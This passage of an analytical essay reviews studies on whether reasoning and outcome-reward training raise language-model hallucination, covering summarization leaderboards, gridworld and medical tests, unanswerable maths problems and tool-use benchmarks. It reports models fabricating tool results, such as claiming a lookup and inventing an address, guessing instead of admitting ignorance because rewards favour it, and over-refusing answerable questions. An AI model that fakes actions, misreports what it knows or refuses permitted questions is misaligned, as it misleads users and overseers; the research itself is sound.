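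The limits of this comparison are easier to see if R1's gap is split in two. Let H(model, setting) be a hallucination rate. Then

H(R1, on) − H(V3, off) = [H(R1, off) − H(V3, off)] + [H(R1, on) − H(R1, off)]

The first bracket is the effect of the different training, measured without thinking. The second is what thinking adds after that training, and only this part can be measured by switching thinking on and off. If outcome rewards had made a model more likely to guess, it might guess just as often with thinking off, and the comparison would show no difference. The "off" setting also can't replace a chat model, because developers train these hybrid models for both ways of answering.

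### R1's reasoning in V3's prompt

For its follow-up post about R1, Vectara put R1's chain of thought for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a separate run, it only added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's usual prompt.

| Summary written by | Reasoning | Hallucination rate (HHEM) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Its own | 14.3% |
| V3 | None | 3.9% |
| V3 | R1's, supplied in the prompt | 3.3% |
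| V3 | Its own, prompted | 1.5% |

The first and third rows use the same reasoning text but different models to write the summaries, and their hallucination rates differ by 11 points, or about eight standard errors if Vectara used its usual 831 documents. R1's chains of thought therefore can't be so full of errors or outside facts that any model reading them would write a bad summary. Vectara concluded that reasoning is probably not the main cause of R1's high rate and guessed that R1's particular training might be.

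The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. V3's hallucination rate was 0.6 points lower with R1's reasoning than without it, a difference of less than one standard error, so the result is also consistent with V3 largely ignoring the reasoning. R1 was trained to base its answer on reasoning it had written itself, while V3 received that reasoning only as part of a prompt. R1's thinking could therefore still harm R1's summaries without harming V3's.

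The missing run is R1 with its thinking suppressed, which is H(R1, off) in the formula. A rate near 14% would mean that R1's weights cause its high hallucination rate, while a rate near 4% would mean that the high rate appears only when R1 thinks. It would also help to know whether details such as "South Korean" first appear in R1's chain of thought or only in the summary, but Vectara did not report this.

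The step-by-step prompt lowered V3's hallucination rate by 2.4 points, about three standard errors. Thinking first can apparently make a model more faithful to its source, at least in V3's case. V3 had learned from an internal R1 model's solutions but was trained to answer briefly. HHEM may have scored V3's written-out steps too, since Vectara doesn't mention removing them, and steps that restate the article could have raised the scores.

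### Effort settings on the summarization leaderboard

Vectara's original leaderboard, which scored summaries of short articles with HHEM, also lists three models at more than one setting. These figures are from Vectara's August 2025 table.

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off | 4.4% | 98 |
| | Thinking on | 4.5% | 100 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal effort | 4.9% | 84 |
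| | High effort | 1.4% | 96 |
| o4-mini | Low effort | 6.8% | 82 |
| | Default | 4.6% | 82 |
| | High effort | 5.1% | 79 |

Thinking made no visible difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hallucination rate, although the standard error of one point could hide a small effect. GPT-5 improved by 3.5 points, about four standard errors, while writing longer summaries. The o4-mini results are less clear, because the fall from low to default effort is just under two standard errors and the slight rise at high effort is well within chance.

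None of the three models became clearly less faithful when it thought more. GPT-5's hallucination rate at high effort was less than a third of its rate at minimal effort. This counts against some commentators' explanation that R1's rate is high because long chains of thought drift away from the source. If that were the cause, GPT-5 should have done worse at high effort.

Vectara ran all six Qwen3 models with thinking off, so the 2.8% listed for Qwen3-32B is the rate of a reasoning-trained model answering directly. This is rare evidence about the effect of reasoning training itself. Qwen3-32B had both reasoning fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Yao and colleagues, and its rate is about the same as the 3.0% of the older chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This suggests that reasoning training caused no obvious increase in hallucination when the model wasn't thinking, but the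 two models have different bases, so the match could be a coincidence.

### Small worlds with known answers

Summarizing a short article needs little thought. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested harder tasks, set in small worlds whose complete state is available to a program. The program can check every answer against that state without an LLM judge, and any answer that contradicts it counts as a hallucination.

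This definition is broader than the two used so far. In one level, a room floods row by row, and the model has to work out which tiles will still be dry at a later step. A model that miscounts has hallucinated by this definition, though most people would call that a reasoning mistake.

The flooding room is one of 33 gridworld levels in which an agent moves among keys, doors, rivers and fires. The model reads a description of what the agent has observed and answers five kinds of questions: reporting what is visible, remembering earlier observations, predicting causes and effects, recognizing when there is too little evidence, and combining several of these. Liu and colleagues gave two models different amounts of thinking.

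| Model | Thinking | All questions | Causal | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 0.8% |
| | Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| | Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| | High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 7.2% | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| | Low | 8.1% | 25.0% | 1.3% |
| | Medium | 7.7% | 24.0% | 1.1% |
| | High | 8.0% | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| | Maximum | 8.1% | 27.1% | 1.2% |

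GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed at about 5% at every thinking budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly with thinking on, mostly on causal questions, and most of the rise came with the first small amount of thinking. The larger Claude Opus 4.6's rate on causal questions rose similarly, from 20.1% to 25.2%. But at medium effort, both Claude models made fewer mistakes about what was directly visible. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting an outcome gives a thinking model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

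The results by level look more like overthinking of easy questions than a general tendency to confabulate. Six of the nine causal levels belong to a group that many models found hard, and on those six Sonnet's average rate fell slightly with medium thinking, from about 30% to 28%. The overall rise must therefore come from the other three levels, which include the flooding room. If all levels count equally, Sonnet's rate on those three rose from about zero without thinking to roughly 16% with it.

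Thinking lowered all three models' hallucination rates on chess questions. Liu and colleagues asked questions such as whether a piece was defended, whether a move would lead to check, and how many pieces one side had lost over a long list of moves with no board shown. With thinking on, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 48.3% to 0.3%, Sonnet's from 39.7% to 19.8%, and Opus's from 33.3% to 24.7%.

Part of this improvement comes from the token limits. Models could use about 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer. With thinking off, a model had almost no room to write out dozens of moves, so these differences are larger than they would be if it could work through the problem in its answer. The same limits applied in the gridworlds, which makes it more surprising that Sonnet did worse there with thinking on.

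The third set of tasks is closer to how people use AI agents. The model reads the record of a software agent's terminal session, up to 60,000 characters long, and answers questions about files, commands and errors. Sonnet was wrong on 20.8% of the 529 questions without thinking and 13.8% with the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 13.6% to 5.1% at low effort, but the improvement was very uneven. The published percentages work out to these counts:

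| GPT-5.5, terminal questions | Wrong, no thinking | Wrong, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or conflicting evidence (104 questions) | 20 | 23 |
| All other questions (425) | 52 | 4 |

Thinking removed almost every error except those in which the model claimed more than the record supported. Liu and colleagues infer that reasoning interferes with abstention in particular, but three extra errors on 104 questions are too few to show that, since the standard error of the difference is about six. At high effort, GPT-5.5 did better on these questions than without thinking, and Sonnet did slightly better at every thinking level. The counts support a narrower conclusion, that thinking greatly reduced other errors but did not reliably help the models recognize missing evidence. PhantomBench's test of effort on invented terms is no clearer, because GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium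 effort than at low but often failed to finish.

### Step-by-step prompts in medicine

Medical questions mix recall with inference, and the evidence on them mostly favors thinking. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. Prompting the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after correcting for multiple tests. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

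The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a medical decision. Most benign additions of the kind R1 made would not count. Physicians who checked the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. If such faults were also common before the prompt was added, it isn't surprising that working through the steps removed many of them. Adding a prompt is also a milder change than reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think without being asked, so the comparison for that model may be between some reasoning and more reasoning.

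A second medical study seems to contradict this, but it compares different models. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports an average hallucination rate of 68.7% for seven reasoning models and 64.7% for the other eight it tested. Four of the seven reasoning models are open, compared with two of the other eight, and open models hallucinated more overall (72.5%, against 62.6% for proprietary models). If every model had the average rate for open or proprietary models, whichever it was, the reasoning group would average 68.3% and the other group 65.1%, so the mix alone would produce about 3.2 of the 4 points.

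### Why thinking can help recall

Thinking can help a model answer factual questions such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", though the reason is less obvious than it is for chess, because the model either remembers the answer or doesn't. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly with thinking on. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions, one a corrected selection from SimpleQA and the other from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

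Gekhman and colleagues wanted to know which answers a model could reach at all, so they sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 42%. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A high pass@k can partly reflect more varied guessing, since many different guesses at a year will eventually include the right one. But pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rose too.

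To find the cause, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | SimpleQA selection | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from filler text with no content. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. To check that the model wasn't simply better in its thinking mode, Gekhman and colleagues also tried using the filler sentence only once, which helped less than repeating it. On the SimpleQA selection, performance rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

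The filler fell further behind real reasoning when the model had many tries, so the content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest as a list with thinking off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. In the Nepalese king example, its reasoning had listed the earlier kings in order, and with that list it could name the tenth. They call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ones to mind in people.

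The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web. On the SimpleQA selection, 41.4% of chains of thought with no false facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the shares were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that difference probably comes from hard questions, which produce both false facts and wrong answers. The effect looked smaller when the team compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Even these slopes may overstate the harm, because some success rates come from as few as ten chains, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. False facts in the reasoning therefore predict a wrong answer, but how often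 they cause it is uncertain.

Factual priming could also explain why a reasoning model might do well on quizzes and badly on faithful summaries. Recalling related facts helps in a quiz, but a faithful summary of a short article has to leave them out. However, V3 did not add more of these facts when it was given R1's reasoning, so if priming is responsible for R1's behavior, it must work together with something in R1's own weights.

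### Wrong answers when a model doesn't know

Gekhman and colleagues measured correct answers but not abstentions, so their results don't show what a thinking model does when it can't recall an answer. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, that measures both recall and whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without tools.

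Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates the hallucination rate as W / (W + A), the formula used earlier for o3, but also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. A separate net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining.

Artificial Analysis labels its entries by reasoning mode and effort, but lists only the top three on each measure in its written results. Its newest pairs compare two high reasoning settings.

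| Model | Measure | Very high effort (xhigh) | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, current version | Accuracy | 67% | 68% (maximum) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, previous version | Accuracy | 66% | 67% (maximum) |
| GPT-6 Astra, previous version | Net score | 43 | 44 (high) |

The previous version's figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page before the October 2026 revision, which removed questions that had become too easy. The sampling error is about one point. Once reasoning effort is high, raising it further appears to do little for recall. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that extra tokens eventually stop helping. These pairs don't show what happens when thinking is off.

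Hallucination rates can be low with reasoning on or off. Before the revision, MiniCPM5-1B with reasoning off had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest. In the current version, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has the lowest rate, 4%.

Comparing two of the current leaders is more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that about 59% of its answers were correct and 5% were wrong. Both models think at length before answering, but Fable, which is more accurate,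 gives roughly four times as many wrong answers. Long thinking is evidently compatible with both high and low hallucination rates, so we have to look to how the developers trained the two models to explain the difference.

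## Training experiments that measure hallucination before and after reinforcement learning

Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show which part of it changed a hallucination rate, so some researchers do the training themselves. They test one model before and after reinforcement learning, and any difference must come from the training run. To link the difference to one ingredient, such as the reward or the long chain of thought, they also need a second run that starts from the same model and changes only that ingredient, which few experiments include.

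### Mathematics problems with something missing

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 40,007 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were chat models. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to estimate how good a response is, whereas GRPO compares responses within a group. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else 0. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 responses, or about five passes through the problems.

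To test whether the models could still refuse, Song and colleagues needed problems that look solvable but aren't. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ordinary problems in one of five ways, with examples like these in its instructions:

- *Deleting key information.* A runner's sponsors pay by the kilometre, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
- *Making key information vague.* A girl has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
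- *Adding an unrealistic condition.* A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.
- *Asking about something absent.* Three people share some marbles, and the problem asks how many a fourth person has.
- *Deleting the question.* The problem describes the ages of two sisters and ends with "How?"

The resulting dataset is called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Two authors checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% correct, so roughly one in eight may still have had an answer or failed in some other way. The SUM test contains 246 human-verified problems.

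In one rewritten problem that shows how a model goes wrong, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original problem, the integers start at 1, but the rewrite leaves out this condition.

The average equals 602/17, which is already in lowest terms, so the number of integers left must be a multiple of 17. Trying each multiple in turn gives exactly four solutions:

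| Integers on the board | How many | Erased number |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 21 |
| 10 to 61 | 52 | 40 |
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 7 |

The original has only the last solution, 7. After ordinary training, a model assumed without basis that there were 18 integers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37. A model whose training included unanswerable problems replied "I don't know", but its reasoning was partly wrong because it said infinitely many combinations would fit.

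Song and colleagues measured refusals on the SUM test, on 600 unanswerable mathematical word problems from UMWP, and on SelfAware, which has 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. After ordinary training, refusals fell for all four models on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards, a drop of about ten standard errors.

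The models usually failed to refuse even before reinforcement learning, when each one's average refusal rate across the three tests was between 0% and 20%. Training made this failure more common. If every response that wasn't a refusal contained an answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from answering 70% of the UMWP problems to answering 92%.

The scoring may exaggerate how rare refusals were. Song and colleagues told the models to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they didn't know the answer, and counted only that exact phrase, so a model that explained what was missing without using it got no credit. Similar chat models had much higher refusal rates on AbstentionBench, which counts any response that points out the problem.

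### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

Song and colleagues also repeated the training with SUM versions replacing 10% of the problems, and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on these. They kept the same starting models, algorithm and number of steps. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with 10% SUM.

| Model | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SelfAware | Refused, SUM test | Average accuracy, five mathematics tests |
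|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 1% / 73% | 52.8% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 2% / 90% | 53.4% / 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 0% / 1% | 49.4% / 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 0% / 75% | 33.8% / 31.8% |

Both runs used reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. This training reduced refusals when every problem had an answer but taught most of the models to refuse when a tenth of the problems had none, so it doesn't in itself destroy the ability to refuse. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, likewise produced honest or bluffing models from the same starting point by changing only the rewards.

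The amount needed varied. Replacing 1% of the problems did little for any model, while the smallest model needed 30% before it refused reliably.

Accuracy on solvable mathematics problems fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and test, and the average change across all 20 was a loss of 2.7 points. The largest losses were on AMC23, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 55% to 47%. That test has only 40 problems, so eight points is about three problems, but all four models lost accuracy on it. Some of the loss may come from flawed SUM problems that still had an answer, because solving them earned no reward.

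Qwen2.5-7B still solved 88% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, so it can have needlessly refused at most 12% of them. It is less clear whether the models refused ordinary factual questions, because the only factual questions in the study were unanswerable. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% on those. The 94% and 99% on SelfAware could therefore mean that the models had learned to recognize unanswerable questions, or that they had learned to refuse most questions that weren't mathematics.

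*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites an example of such over-refusal from the HalluLens benchmark, where Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers on one factual task but refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. Counting the SUM-trained models' refusals on TriviaQA would show whether those models have the same problem.

### Calls to tools that don't exist

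Many models can use tools, which are functions such as a weather lookup or a web search. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software runs the function and returns the result. A model can hallucinate by calling a function that doesn't exist or by making up a function's result.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests, each with 296 requests, one per tool. In the first, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that the necessary tool isn't available. When asked to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

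DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. Its instructions defined hallucination as including claiming that the missing tool exists, calling it, trying to create a tool for the job, and answering the request directly. The rate therefore includes calls to the missing tool as well as invented addresses, although such a call would usually just produce an error message.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tasks that required several tools, using the published ReCall method. The model had to think before each tool call, and its reward depended on the task's outcome. They also trained the same starting model with the same data, reward and settings but without the thinking. They tried two remedies on the model trained with thinking.

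| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With thinking, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With thinking, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with thinking more than doubled the first rate and raised the second to its maximum. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, and the model improved on an independent test of real tool use, so the training hadn't simply damaged it.

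Every training task came with the tools it needed, just as every problem in Song and colleagues' ordinary runs had an answer. A model trained only on such tasks never gets a reward for detecting that something is missing, so it isn't surprising that it keeps calling tools when there are none.

A separate run on GSM8K is more surprising because it involved no tools. As the model's accuracy on these problems improved, its hallucination rates on both tool tests rose. This suggests that rewarding correct answers in mathematics can change how a model behaves on quite different tasks. The drop in refusals on SelfAware's factual questions after mathematics training also suggests this. It is therefore possible that R1's outcome rewards affected its summaries.

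### Whether thinking or the reward is responsible

Yin and colleagues conclude from the matched run that the rise in hallucination is tied more to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. The rates rose by 55.4 and 45.3 points with thinking, and by 6.6 and 8.9 points, or about 1.7 and 2.2 standard errors, without it.

However, reward also rose much less in the run without thinking, by 0.06 compared with 0.23 in the run with thinking. If hallucination had risen in proportion to reward, the increases in the run without thinking would have been about 14 and 12 points. The observed increases were smaller, but with a standard error of four points, only the first difference is large enough to suggest that thinking had an effect of its own. Yin and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps, so a fairer comparison could use a version from the run with thinking whose reward was also about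 0.28.

They also compared models that other developers had trained:

| Chat model or setting / reasoning model or setting | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct / R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% / 74.3% | 54.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off / on | 4.1% / 5.4% | 36.2% / 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 5.1% / 8.8% | 46.6% / 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (July 2025), Instruct / Thinking | 3.4% / 29.4% | 24.0% / 32.1% |
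| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% / 17.6% | 33.8% / 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, Instruct / Thinking | 1.0% / 4.4% | 15.5% / 21.3% |

The reasoning model or setting has the higher hallucination rate in all twelve comparisons. Switching thinking on made a clear difference in only one of the four Qwen3 cases, the 8-billion-parameter model with an irrelevant tool. The distilled model was not itself trained with reinforcement learning.

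R1 did worse than V3 on both tool tests, each by a little over two standard errors. The result was the opposite on questions that a supplied article doesn't answer, where R1 invented fewer answers than V3. The tool comparison has weaknesses, since R1 was also the judge, and in the test with an irrelevant tool the prompt told reasoning models, but not chat models, to think before calling a function. Still, the two sets of results show that R1's caution depends on the task. A model trained to finish tasks may be more likely to hallucinate when asked to carry out an action than when asked a question about an article.

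### Changes inside the model, and the cost of the remedies

Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the model's internal activations before and after training on GSM8K. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (matching). Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. They interpret this to mean that training on mathematics disturbed how the model handles tools.

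A result in their appendix complicates this account. In the model trained on tools, similarity in the early layers fell to about 0.86–0.88 for both tool tasks and mathematics problems. This model hallucinated on at least 90% of requests in both tests, so if disturbed representations of tool requests cause the hallucinations, one might expect similarity to fall further for tool tasks than for mathematics. However, the tool tasks in the appendix came from the training collection rather than the hallucination tests, so the two analyses aren't fully comparable.

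They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. In the late layers, it was about 64% accurate, a little over 14 percentage points better than guessing. That is a weak signal, and it doesn't show what produces the hallucinations.

Warning the model not to use any tools it hadn't explicitly received had almost no effect. DPO on pairs of honest and hallucinated responses reversed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination on both tests, but it also lost almost half of the improvement in reward. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from one DPO run. Song and colleagues' models learned to refuse during reinforcement learning and lost a few points of accuracy. Mathematics and tool use may differ, but neither study added impossible requests to the tool training.

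### False statements in correct responses

The experiments so far measure whether a model abstains when it should. Outcome rewards might also teach it false facts, because the reward for a correct answer strengthens everything in the response, including mistakes in the chain of thought. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested this with six models of up to 30 billion parameters.

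Their illustration is a response that correctly names Mount Everest after suggesting along the way that the mountain is in Arizona. GRPO makes the whole response more probable. To find out whether the model retains such claims, Atmakuru and Goyal trained it on 3,609 factual questions, took false statements from the reasoning in correct responses, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They then tested the model at eight points during training and calculated

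memorization score = average rate of choosing the false statement afterwards − rate just before the training step

The average score was 4.83 percentage points for false statements from rewarded responses and 0.17 points for false statements the models produced on questions outside the training set. The effect appeared in all six models and on both question sets, TriviaQA and one about long stories and articles.

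It made almost no difference whether the model had taken the false statement back later in its reasoning. The effect was also stronger for hard questions, which fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. If only one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, but if 12 are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.6. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct response.

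Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After the training step, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average, but there was no consistent change on questions outside the training set. A KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalizes a model for moving too far from the original, lowered the memorization score by only about half a point.

These results show a real side effect, but they don't measure how often users would see it. Each multiple-choice question had the false statement as its designated answer and plausible distractors as the other options, so the test measures a preference for one false claim over alternatives that may also be false. Accuracy on new questions improved over two rounds of training, by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 points on the stories. A model could easily become more accurate overall while also learning some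 of its own errors.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of practising on the question, because the unrewarded false statements in the control group came from questions that the models never trained on. False statements from incorrect responses to the training questions would be a better control, since training makes those responses less probable.

### Confident errors, long answers and supplied passages

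Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how confidence changes across successive stages of Tülu 3's post-training by asking the 8-billion-parameter models 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
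|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The last stage added 231 confident errors, an increase of 37%. It also added about three times as many confident correct answers, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose only slightly. Preference training, the method behind many ordinary chat models, added more confident errors than outcome rewards did. In the AbstentionBench tests, these models also became slightly less likely to abstain after the last stage, so both results suggest a small effect in the expected direction. The figures are somewhat uncertain because two other tables in the same study conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

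The Olmo 3 models show the opposite result on longer answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version after each training stage, checking the individual claims in its answers. The outcome-reward stage increased the share of claims that the evidence supported. This version doesn't write long chains of thought, but the result shows that outcome rewards can accompany more reliable factual writing.

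Experiments on faithfulness to a supplied text are rarer. The closest is *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a small distilled version of R1 on questions with a passage containing the answer. An LLM judge found that the passage supported 66.2% of the model's answers before ordinary GRPO and 77.3% after. Support rose on all five question collections. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 44.9 to 38.7.

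The fall in F1 is odd for a model trained to give correct answers, but it may partly reflect longer or differently worded answers, which lower F1 even when they are right. Nie and colleagues also report that training on outcomes alone made the chain of thought less faithful. This fits Atmakuru and Goyal's finding that bad reasoning can be rewarded when the answer is correct.

The improvement in faithfulness may not extend to summaries. When the answer is in the passage, a model usually has to follow the passage to be correct, so a reward for correctness indirectly encourages faithfulness. A summary has no single correct answer, and a model can make it unfaithful by adding a true detail from memory. Nie and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason, so their result can't show what happens when a chat model first becomes a reasoning model.

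### Applying the results to R1

The largest effects come from small models with narrow training. Song and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, and the model whose tool hallucinations nearly tripled was trained only on tool tasks. R1 is far larger, and its training also included general examples and preference rewards. A modest amount of different training material can change the results a lot, as it did in the 10% SUM runs, but DeepSeek did not say how many of its examples taught R1 to admit it had no answer.

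Another difference is that Song and colleagues appended the "I don't know" instruction to every question. In the ordinary runs, answering "I don't know" never earned a reward, so training discouraged the same response they measured. A developer who never offers that option might see a smaller drop in refusals, because a model that rarely refuses during training has few refusals to discourage.

R1's results don't suggest a large loss of the ability to refuse. Its hallucination rates on the tool tests were only 7 and 9 points above V3's, compared with increases of 45 to 55 points in the small model trained on tools. The gaps between R1 and V3 may understate the effect of outcome rewards, because DeepSeek also used them to train V3.

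In discussing mixed pipelines, Hu and colleagues contrast Yao and colleagues' favorable results with *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), which they cite as showing that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning. But Li and Ng's opening evidence compares released models, including V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, so it has the same limits as other comparisons of same-base pairs. Li and Ng also read 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 hadn't, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. They did not report a matching sample of questions that only R1 got right, which would show whether reasoning prevented as many errors as it caused.

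None of these training experiments tested summarization before and after reinforcement learning. They mostly concern failures to refuse and false statements. The extra material in R1's human-checked summaries was mostly true, so even a strong effect on refusals wouldn't explain it.

The Olmo 3 family would allow a more direct test. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the family's chat and reasoning models share an early fine-tuning stage and then separate, and the developers released models from the later stages of both branches. Scoring summaries from each released model with the same detector would show whether any gap in hallucination rates first appears during reinforcement learning or at an earlier stage.

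## What reward arithmetic predicts, and what happens when the reward is changed

In several of these training experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers became less likely to say "I don't know." Simple arithmetic predicts this, because "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns something. The arithmetic also predicts how the behavior should change if wrong answers are penalized more or abstaining is penalized less, and researchers have now trained models with such rewards.

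### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even when the model guesses someone's birthday at random.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. The average reward for answering becomes

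p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, when it is more than 90% sure. If abstaining earns an amount a instead of zero, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c).

For example, a GRPO group might contain eight responses to one question, of which one is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. Under the plain reward, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. These values give the following advantages:

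| Reward for correct / wrong / abstaining | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention | Average of the six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.13 |
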